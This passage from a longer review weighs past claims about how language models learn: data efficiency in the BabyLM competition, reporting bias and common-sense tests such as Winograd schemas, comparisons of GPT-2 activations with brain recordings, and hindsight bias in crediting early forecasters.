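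BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how far researchers can reduce the amount of text needed by using better methods. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes its two standard tracks, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words, or about 60 million and 600 million characters. A child has heard roughly 50 million words by age five, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

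In their review, the best model scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, compared with roughly 90 per cent for an individual person. Those are impressive scores for so little text. But a version of GPT-2 trained on 100 million words scored only 75 per cent, and small models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists use to argue for inborn grammar. They were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help.

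The comparison with children also favours the models. The rules count each word only once, however many times a model trains on it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the current limit on training, including repeats, as 100 million words for the smaller track and 1 billion for the larger. Competitors can choose their own text, and the best model on BLiMP trained partly on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model. It could therefore benefit indirectly from text outside its word limit.

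Wilcox (2025), writing with other organisers of the competition, concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. In their review, Bazin and colleagues instead stress that the models don't consistently reach human level on any of the grammar tests they covered. They also found that training on speech to children rather than Wikipedia had no consistent effect. Both views are compatible with the BLiMP scores, but neither group has shown that 100 million words can produce anything like GPT-3's range of abilities.

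Developers may be able to train models on less text by using more computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied models trained on 200 million tokens of text, about 800 million characters. The researchers went through the text repeatedly, used larger models with stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited computing power, this approach would perform as well as their ordinary method with 5.17 times less text. A single model an eighth of the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83 per cent of the benefit of combining the models.

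The researchers predict that the saving would persist with larger amounts of text. If it held for GPT-3, the model would need about 230 billion characters instead of 1,200 billion. The lower figure is still 23 times the top of Mahoney's range.

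## Is the necessary knowledge in text at all?

More text helps a machine only if the text contains the necessary knowledge. People seldom write down what every reader already knows, for example that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen. Several critics therefore argued that a machine trained on text would lack common sense, however much text it had.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the philosopher who had doubted Harris's link between meaning and distribution, applied this argument to translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers immediately choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are, but no dictionary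 or translation program contained that information.

In a 1949 memorandum that helped start research on machine translation, Warren Weaver suggested that enough surrounding words would settle the meaning of any ambiguous word. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader. He argued that a computer could hold the whole book in memory and still lack the knowledge that toy boxes don't fit inside fountain pens. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen", except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

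Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing facts. He called a machine with a universal encyclopaedia "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People work these facts out when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

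Bar-Hillel's view that translation requires knowledge of the world is *borne out*. His claim that no imaginable program could have that knowledge is *not borne out*, because language models later did well on many sentences that require it.

### Cyc, carrots and a Chinese dictionary

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project to build something like the machine Bar-Hillel had dismissed. His staff wrote common-sense rules in a logical language, for example that people who have died stop buying things. Lenat reasoned that a machine couldn't get such rules from an encyclopaedia, because encyclopaedia writers assume their readers already know them. He expected his staff to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough of it to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading.

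In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. By 2017 his team had put in well over 1,000, and Cyc still depended on people to write its rules. His belief that hand-written knowledge had to come first is *not borne out*, since GPT-3 started with none.

In 2015, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus could still find many easy questions that the programs of the day couldn't answer, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. They reviewed hand-written logic, collecting facts from the web, and asking the public for facts, and thought all three fell far short. They also warned that a program could handle the few very common situations and still make constant mistakes, because there are so many rare ones. This was a fair account of the programs of 2015. Their grade on whether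 a machine needs senses is *never claimed*.

Stevan Harnad's 1990 argument for grounding was about meaning rather than missing facts. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Like Glenberg and Robertson's traveller, they would find each word defined only by other words they didn't understand. Harnad thought the most basic words had to be connected to the senses, but that others could be learned from descriptions. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise the first one they see. He thought the only workable way to connect language to the senses was to start with the senses and build up to language.

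Harnad asked whether a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine itself, and test scores can't settle that. His claim about the route is *not borne out* as a guide to engineering. LLaVA-1.5, a system that answers questions about pictures, connects an image-processing network to a language model that had already learned from text.

### Why murders outnumber blinks

In 2013 Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared what people write about with what actually happens. They used Google's counts of words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text:

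| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that treated these counts as a record of events would estimate that people commit murder seven times as often as they blink. This is an extreme case of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often people write them down. Gordon and Van Durme gave two main reasons for it. People leave out what their readers can work out for themselves, so they might mention that a man has one leg but not that a man has two. They also write about what interests them. Motorcycles in the United States had 101,474 crashes in 2006 and aeroplanes had 83, but plane crashes came up more than twice as often in the web text.

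The exact ratios depend on the counting method. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that extracts general statements from text. It recorded blinking slightly more often than murder, partly because it discarded any mention of murder that didn't specify a victim. But it found nearly a million statements that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

Entering facts by hand doesn't remove the problem either. Lenat said that Cyc had once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its database from that time were.

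Gordon and Van Durme warned that reporting bias might, at worst, be "an upper bound" on how much human knowledge a machine could learn from text. But they pointed out that people often reveal what they don't state. "Both my legs hurt" suggests that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break. Nobody would bother to write that a tree had no branches unless trees usually had them.

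### The colour of a banana

Mahoney was more optimistic, because he suspected that a machine could learn from words anything that people can test in words. A blind person can say what colour the sky is because somebody has told them. A computer could do it too, he wrote, since Google found more pages containing "the sky is blue" than "the sky is green". He made exceptions for swimming and for recognising a particular face or a new smell, but thought no verbal test could check for these.

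Counting pages gives the right color for the sky but not for bananas. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana". People expect bananas to be yellow, so they have less reason to mention it.

A language model can still recover the usual colour by using the rest of the sentence. Suppose its training text contains these phrases, with invented counts:

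| Phrase | Times with "yellow" | Times with "green" |
|---|---|---|
| a ... banana | 90 | 200 |
| the bananas were still ... | 1 | 50 |
| the bananas had turned ... | 60 | 2 |
| as ... as a banana | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 191 | 252 |

A program that compares only the totals will answer that bananas are green. But a language model must predict the colour in each context. If it learns that bananas start green and become yellow, it might raise the probability of "yellow" after "the bananas had turned" from 1/8 to 1/2. That shortens the word's code from 3 bits to 1, so training favours the change. Other sentences will show that people wait for bananas to ripen before eating them. The model can combine these clues to complete "A ripe banana is" with "yellow", even if that sentence never appeared in its training text.

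Early language models only partly overcame the bias that Gordon and Van Durme described. In 2020 Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that the models estimated the likelihood of common but seldom mentioned actions better than raw counts did. But the models also overestimated very rare events, which made the bias worse.

In 2021, Cory Paik and colleagues asked people about the usual colours of 521 everyday objects, and compared their answers with those of language models and with the colours mentioned in text. The answers of models trained only on text were closer to the text than to people's answers. Models also trained on images matched people more closely. Both studies are evidence that reporting bias affects language models, but they are weaker evidence that text can't correct it, because they used models much smaller than GPT-3.

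### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that used sentences much like Bar-Hillel's. One is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine has to work out whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis.

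The pairs make it hard to cheat. A program that always chooses the nearest noun gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one wrong. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" doesn't qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly machines caught up. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a related set of pronoun problems, where guessing would have scored close to half. Several entrants had given their programs just the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

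A language model can take the test without being trained for it. The tester replaces "it" with each noun and checks whether the model gives "is too large" a higher probability after "because the trophy" or after "because the suitcase". OpenAI tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 273 of the original sentences. It also tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on WinoGrande, a much larger collection that its creators had filtered to remove easy clues. The scores are percentages, and guessing would score 50:

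| System | Original sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Best result before GPT-2 | 63.7 | |
| GPT-2 | 70.7 | |
| GPT-3, no examples | 88.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3, many examples | 88.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4, five examples | | 87.5 |
| People | At least 92 | 94.0 |

GPT-2's common sense was still patchy. OpenAI admitted that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

By the end of 2019 another model, with further training on such problems, had scored 90.1 per cent on the original sentences. Kocijan and colleagues judged that machines had defeated the test, but did not conclude that they had acquired common sense. They pointed out that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. They also reported that models often chose the right noun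 but couldn't pick the right explanation. The sentences covered only part of common sense and included very little about, for instance, what people believe about each other's beliefs.

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the paper's authors, helped to create the test, so they were criticising their own work. An experiment by Yanai Elazar and colleagues supported their criticism. Scores dropped significantly once the researchers removed such clues and marked the answers more strictly. But the experiment tested models trained for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusions don't cover models that had learned only from ordinary text. GPT-3 was one of these, and it scored within a few points of people on the original sentences.

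Kocijan and colleagues also say that Douglas Hofstadter was right to warn, in a 2011 email, that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. His warning fits some of the specialised systems well, but it fits GPT-3 poorly, because GPT-3 learned to handle pronouns as a by-product of predicting all sorts of text.

These results show that GPT-3 could learn from text a good deal about what fits inside what, knowledge that Bar-Hillel had thought no program could use, though they don't settle whether it had common sense. The trophy sentence is weak evidence, because hundreds of articles have quoted it and a model could have memorised the answer. The scores over hundreds of less famous sentences are more convincing.

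### Colours, tastes and feet

People can describe physical size fairly easily. Knowledge from the senses seems harder to describe, and Robert French had relied on this difficulty when he proposed using subtle associations to expose machines.

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models trained only on text represent colour words similarly when the colours look similar to people. They found a significant correspondence, which was stronger for warm colours than for cool ones. A model can therefore learn some of how colours relate, such as orange being closer to red than to blue, without any images.

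Raja Marjieh and colleagues went further in a study first circulated in 2023. They had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and three other kinds of sensation. The ratings correlated with people's in all six cases, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the colour ratings. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but this didn't clearly improve its judgements of colour. But the researchers gave each colour as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could get some of the colour ratings right just by comparing the numbers.

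The clearest evidence of a gap comes from a 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, which compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. Some scales covered non-sensory matters such as emotion, while others asked how strongly people experience what the word names through each sense, or through actions with a part of the body such as the foot. The models matched people best on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory scales, and worst on the movement scales. Models that were also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales.

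This result counts against Mahoney, because both the question and the answer are in words. Evidence from blind people also complicates his example. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about what animals look like. The two groups agreed fairly well about size, shape and texture, but disagreed most about colour, which the sighted participants found easiest to describe. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was, rather than remember descriptions. So even people don't always learn a colour that others could easily have told them.

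Mahoney could reply that a model could learn everyone's ratings if someone published them in a table, but that makes his claim almost impossible to refute. A more useful version is that the text people ordinarily write is enough for any verbal test. That version is *partly borne out*, because models learned most of the common sense in these tests from ordinary text but matched people less well on experiences involving the body.

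### Captions leave things out too

Adding images may not fill the gaps, because models usually learn to connect images with words from captions, and people leave things out of captions too. Someone who posts a photograph of two pets will probably write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog". Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1 per cent of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion images from the web, usefully describe where things are.

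They then tested OpenCLIP models, which learned from LAION to match images with captions. Asked to choose among four captions such as "a mug under a table" and "a mug on a table", the models were right 26 to 31 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The models did much worse than chance with the word "not", apparently because they ignored it. Larger models and more training data improved counting somewhat, but made little or no difference to the other skills. In 2025 Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues had also found that models of this kind often did no better than chance on negation.

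More recent designs did much better on some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model from Google, identified positions correctly 98.5 per cent of the time. The highest score on negation was only 64.7 per cent, from OpenAI's o1. Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Because the developers keep their training data secret, it is hard to tell whether larger models or better captions caused the improvement.

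Kamath and colleagues had people describe 100 photographs, using different instructions. With the instructions from a standard collection, only 2 per cent of the captions said that something was absent, and 2 per cent referred to what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52 and 44 per cent. People could therefore easily put the missing information into words, but had left it out because the instructions didn't ask for it.

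The researchers didn't have the resources to train a large model on such captions, but they gave LLaVA-1.5 brief extra training on about 26,000 examples. When 39 per cent of these involved counting, the model got 54.4 per cent of counting questions right, compared with 50.7 per cent after the same amount of more typical training. The improvement was small, but it suggests that the model's design was not what limited its counting.

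Gordon and Van Durme's warning about an upper bound is *partly borne out*. Reporting bias does limit models, but the bound is much higher than the two researchers' counts would suggest, because models learn from what sentences imply as well as what they state. Developers can also raise the bound by asking people to write down what they would normally leave out.

### Knowing about swimming and being able to swim

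Mahoney's exceptions for swimming, faces and smells are *borne out*. A model that can explain the breaststroke perfectly still can't swim, so the advocates of grounding were right that words are not enough for physical skill. Their stronger claim, that a machine without senses would lack common sense, is *not borne out* on verbal tests.

In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting system, RT-2, could follow instructions that required knowledge from the web. Told to pick up the extinct animal, for example, it chose a toy dinosaur. It could also apply the movements it had learned from the robot recordings to unfamiliar objects, but its developers reported that the web data had not taught it any new movements.

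## Does the human brain understand language by predicting it?

Some early advocates of prediction argued that if people become intelligent by predicting what comes next, a machine might too. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded the company behind the PalmPilot, made this case in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He considered prediction the main job of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and wanted engineers to build machines on the same principle.

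Hawkins could be right about prediction in machines even if he was wrong about it in people. Psychologists first used reading times to test whether people understand language by predicting it. From about 2020, neuroscientists tested this by comparing GPT-2 with recordings of brain activity.

### Surprise and reading time

John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 developed surprisal theory. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2020) summarizes it as the claim that a word's difficulty is directly proportional to its surprisal, which is another name for its code length. A word with a surprisal of 3 bits should therefore be three times as difficult as a word with a surprisal of 1 bit.

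Hale and Levy calculated these probabilities from grammars, so they were not proposing to replace grammar with word prediction. One of Hale's examples was "The horse raced past the barn fell". Readers take "raced" for the main verb, and a probabilistic grammar also gives that reading a higher probability. The surprisal of "fell" is therefore very high, and readers stumble on that word.

Language models allowed researchers to test the theory on ordinary text. For *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020), Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues trained more than two dozen models on up to 42 million tokens. They used each model's surprisals to predict how long people spent on each word, after allowing for its length and frequency. Reading time rose roughly linearly with surprisal, and models with lower perplexity generally predicted it better. Hao and colleagues found a less consistent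 pattern. Among neural networks of the same design trained on the same Wikipedia text, perplexity had no visible relation to how well the models predicted reading times.

Larger models reversed the trend. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that larger versions of GPT-2 and similar models predicted text better but matched reading times worse. The larger models gave names too high a probability to account for how long readers spent on them, probably because they had memorized more of their training data. That year, Oh and Schuler also found that the match was best after about two billion tokens of training and then declined. This makes sense if even a small model predicts text better than people do, as Shlegeris and colleagues found. Reading time depends on what the reader expects, which is hard to estimate from a model that predicts text much better than the reader does.

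In 2024 Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues tested 2,000 readers on sentences like Hale's and found that they slowed down much more than the models' surprisals predicted. Hale and Levy's theory is *partly borne out*, since it works well for ordinary reading but not for the sentences readers find hardest. They *never claimed* that prediction leads to general intelligence.

### Clark's prediction machine and its critics

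In 2013, the philosopher Andy Clark made the much broader claim that brains are essentially prediction machines. He drew on the theory of predictive coding. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* explains that, in this theory, the brain compares a prediction with the incoming signal at every level, from sounds up to meaning. In an influential 1999 model of vision, predictions travel down the levels and only the errors travel up. Similarly, in Schmidhuber's history compression, a network passes on only the inputs it failed to predict.

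The predictor Clark describes has senses and a body, and it acts partly to make its predictions come true. His grade on whether a machine could become intelligent by predicting text is *never claimed*.

Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani argued in 2016 that prediction can help people learn and understand language but is probably not necessary for either. They pointed out that most of the evidence for prediction came from experiments that encouraged it, that some people seem to predict very little, and that everyday speech is often too unclear to predict. *Language Processing as Cue Integration*, also from before the GPT models, adds that predictive theories of language were not yet detailed enough to make clear predictions.

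About 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, electrodes on the scalp record a larger electrical response called the N400. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, even surprisals from n-gram models, which measure how improbable a word is given the words just before it, predict the size of this response. The listener may have expected a different word, or may have expected nothing and found this one hard to fit into the sentence. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* endorses the view that comprehension probably involves both prediction and this later fitting. Because the N400 could reflect either process, researchers need evidence from before a word begins to show that people predict it.

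### How researchers fit a language model to a brain

Researchers usually give a person and a language model the same text, then test whether the model's internal values can predict the person's brain activity. When they use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), they measure this activity through changes in blood flow in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels.

For each voxel, the researchers find the weighted sum of the model's internal values that best matches the signal. Suppose a model had two values per sentence, and the best rule for one voxel was twice the first plus the second. For a new sentence with values of 3 and 1, the rule predicts a response of 7. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600 values per token in each layer, so its rule has 1,600 weights. The researchers fit only these weights and leave the language model unchanged. They then correlate the predicted and measured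 responses to text they did not use to fit the rule.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied this method to 43 models and three sets of recordings. They divided each correlation by a ceiling, an estimate of how well the recordings of other people could predict the same signal. The largest GPT-2 did best overall:

| Recording | People | Material | Ceiling (correlation) | GPT-2's score, % of ceiling |
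|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences, read in short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100 |
| Electrodes on the brain | 5 | 52 sentences, read word by word | 0.17 | Close to 100 |
| fMRI | 5 | Stories of about five minutes, heard | 0.20 | 32 |

The scores near 100 per cent are less impressive than they sound, because a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the signal. The ceiling excludes the rest as noise or as specific to one person.

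Across the 43 models, those that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Scores on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022), which used brain recordings of 102 people, also linked models' resemblance to the brain to how well they predict words.

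It was harder to explain why, in Schrimpf's study, GPT-2 scored about half of the ceiling on average before training, when its weights were random and it could not predict anything. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer design might itself be somewhat brain-like.

### Signals from before the word

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for prediction more directly in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast. Another 50 people read the transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words in turn. On average, they were right 28 per cent of the time, almost the same as Shlegeris's players. Taking the group's most common guess for each word raised this to about 37 per cent, similar to the 36 per cent for GPT-2's top choice.

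The researchers then fitted the patients' brain signals to a list of numbers representing each word. The fit was better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. They also examined words that GPT-2 got wrong. For example, after "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's top choice was "ocean", but the podcast's next words include "rainforest". For these words, the signal beforehand matched GPT-2's prediction, and the signal afterwards matched the word that the patients heard.

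This is weaker evidence of prediction than it looks, because a word is related to the words before it. "Our story begins deep in the" already suggests oceans and forests, so a brain that was only processing those words could produce a signal that matched "ocean". The early signal remained when Goldstein and colleagues removed the information carried by the immediately preceding word, and when they separately removed repeated word pairs. However, a word can also be related to words further back.

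In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to things that cannot predict, including the sound of the speech itself, and found the same apparent signs of prediction. The method can therefore detect "prediction" where there is none, which seriously weakens the original evidence. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) confirms that the early signal survives the simpler controls, but reports that it changes over time differently from the signal after the word. The paper concludes that the brain is not activating the coming word early.

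Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories to test how far ahead the brain predicts. GPT-2's activations for the current word reached a correlation of at best 0.23 with the recordings, about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling. Adding its activations for seven later words improved the fit most, by 23 per cent, when these were the second to the eighth words ahead. Eight words take about three seconds to say. Regions at the front of the brain seemed to predict further ahead than those that process sound.

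If this is right, the brain differs from GPT-2, which is trained to predict only the next token. But the added values came from words that the listeners had not yet heard. Later words share a topic with earlier ones, so these values could improve the fit by describing the present topic better. The improvement was smaller with words that GPT-2 generated itself, as expected under either explanation.

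### Brains that translate into German

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models match the brain because they learn generally useful features of language, and that predicting words is only one way to learn them. They fitted 97 sets of internal values from various language systems to fMRI recordings of five people, who each listened to about five hours of podcasts. Like Schrimpf and colleagues, they found that sets that were better at predicting the next word matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85. But the match with the brain correlated just as strongly, at 0.86, with how well a set could reproduce all the others.

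They then measured how well each set could reproduce the internal values of a program that translates English into German. The sets that did this better also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.78. By Schrimpf's reasoning, this would mean that the listeners' brains were translating into German, but none of the five listeners spoke fluent German.

Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of the smallest GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, this layer should explain some of the fMRI signal that earlier layers don't. They found that it explained nothing beyond what the ninth of the twelve layers did. Defenders of predictive coding could reply that the brain predicts ideas rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but want defenders to state what evidence would count against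 it. They don't claim to have refuted predictive coding, and they acknowledge that fMRI may be too slow and coarse to detect it.

### Scores from sentence length and position

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a more basic problem with the tests on Schrimpf's main set of recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues held out sentences at random, so a held-out sentence's neighbours were often used to fit the rule. Brain signals recorded close together in time tend to be similar, so a rule can do well by predicting similar responses to neighbouring sentences.

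To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which sentences came close together in the same passage, with no information about language. It outperformed the largest GPT-2, and accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT-2 explained in one of the two reading experiments and 63 per cent in the other.

When they held out whole passages instead, the GPT-2 layers that had seemed to match the brain best were among the worst. An untrained GPT-2 explained nothing that sentence length and position in the passage didn't already explain, which removes the main reason for thinking that the transformer design is brain-like. For the trained model, length, position and word lists that ignore context explained most of the match, and word senses and sentence structure added a little. So GPT-2 does match the brain in these recordings, but much of the match seems to arise because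 both respond to which words a sentence contains.

These problems also affect a finding about how much text a model needs to match brain recordings. Using the same reading experiments as Schrimpf, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that a GPT-2 model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years, matched fMRI recordings almost as well as models trained on far more. Even if the finding holds, it doesn't show that the model was as capable as those trained on more text.

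### The newest comparisons

Recent work has found more resemblances between language models and the brain, but there is less agreement about what they mean. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that successive layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 match successive moments of activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) finds that both this ordering and the overall match with brain activity improve with larger models and longer contexts. The ordering also appeared for the least predictable quarter of words, so it doesn't seem to depend on successful prediction.

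*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models match brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, but surprisal did not explain why some layers match better than others. The paper argues that the match may mostly reflect word meanings that models and brains represent in similar ways.

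Jia is the most sceptical. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) required models to do better than controls such as random numbers and the model's own values shifted in time, and none of its 146 final comparisons passed. But each comparison had to pass several tests at once, and few recordings were complete enough for all of them. In one of the three main sets of recordings, even one person's brain activity did not resemble another's closely enough to pass, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence that it differs from the brain.

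### What a good fit can establish

A good fit shows that a model's internal values contain some of the same information as the brain signal, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the brain acquired this information by predicting words, because other kinds of learning could lead to similar features. Antonello and Huth suggest that finding a neural circuit that learns language by predicting it would be much stronger evidence.

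Hawkins's argument was about how people learn, but these recordings come from people who had already learned their language. A listener who constantly predicts words could have learned them in some other way. Schrimpf's scores also come from regions that respond selectively to language. People do much of their reasoning elsewhere in the brain, so even a perfect fit in the language regions would reveal little about general intelligence.

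Hawkins's conclusion about machines is *partly borne out*. Training on prediction produced a wide range of abilities, but the GPT models learned from text instead of continuous sensory input, and their design is not based on the neocortex. Clark's view, as a claim about language, is also *partly borne out*. People can predict many words and read expected ones faster, but nobody has shown that understanding depends on prediction. Huettig and Mani's warning that it was too early to call all language processing predictive is *borne out*. Their stronger claim, that people can learn a language without predicting it, remains open.

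## How much of the credit is hindsight?

Today's readers know that GPT-4 exists, which affects which old remarks about neural networks look wise, whose remarks they look up, and how generously they interpret vague ones. We can test the grades by asking whether a reader who didn't know the outcome would have found the same claims in the same texts.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much learning an outcome changes people's idea of how likely it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of each possible outcome, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurka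 victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage, while four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one, a different outcome for each group.

English-speaking students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent. Those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not told, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

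In the second experiment, he told students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed the answers of others who had not known the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both studies also looked at depression and their conclusions are worded almost identically.

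*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found a hindsight effect about as large as Fischhoff's. But people who had first answered in hindsight lowered their average estimate from 58.9 to 49.2 per cent when asked to answer in foresight, which was about right. Hindsight bias therefore seems to be real but variable, and people may be able to correct for it if they try.

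Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important. The passage about the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 4.28 if they knew no outcome, 5.78 if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had.

Hindsight also changes which parts of an old paper stand out. A reader of Schmidhuber's 1992 paper on history compression would probably have taken the hierarchy of networks as its main proposal, and the advice to train a network on prediction first as a side remark. A reader of Goodman's 2001 paper would have remembered the abandoned hope before the suggestion that almost any machine learning problem could be a language modelling problem. Both ideas are in the texts, so their grades don't change. But they stand out now because of what happened later, so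 they are weaker evidence that either man knew where the field was going.

### The people nobody asks

Suppose 200 researchers had each chosen one of ten routes to general intelligence at random. About 20 would have chosen prediction. After GPT-3, interviewers would have asked only those 20 how they knew, though all 200 would have had reasons for their choice.

Chess was one of the routes that failed. Some early AI researchers thought that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Their argument resembles the case for prediction, because both infer that a machine will be intelligent if it masters a task that seems to require intelligence. Computers mastered chess without gaining any other abilities. People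 who favoured prediction therefore deserve more credit if they gave a reason why text was different. Hinton's point that good prediction requires a model of what the writer believes is such a reason, because people write about almost everything.

The surviving record is also a poor sample of what people thought. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and the subjects of one interview series. Contractors for Yudkowsky's institute assembled the original collection, and most of the interviews appeared on the institute's forum, LessWrong. People from other circles might have collected quite different forecasts. Most early AI papers contained no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to publish one.

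Muehlhauser dealt with unreliable quotations by going back to the original sources and looking for the earliest dated version of each claim. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and later recalled that he had agreed with John McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range was from 1981, so there is no reliable 1970 source for either forecast.

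This method can establish what someone wrote, but readers still know how things turned out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI impressed Muehlhauser, but he admitted he would never know how it read to someone unaware of what happened in the following 50 years.

### Mahoney in 2009 and 2023

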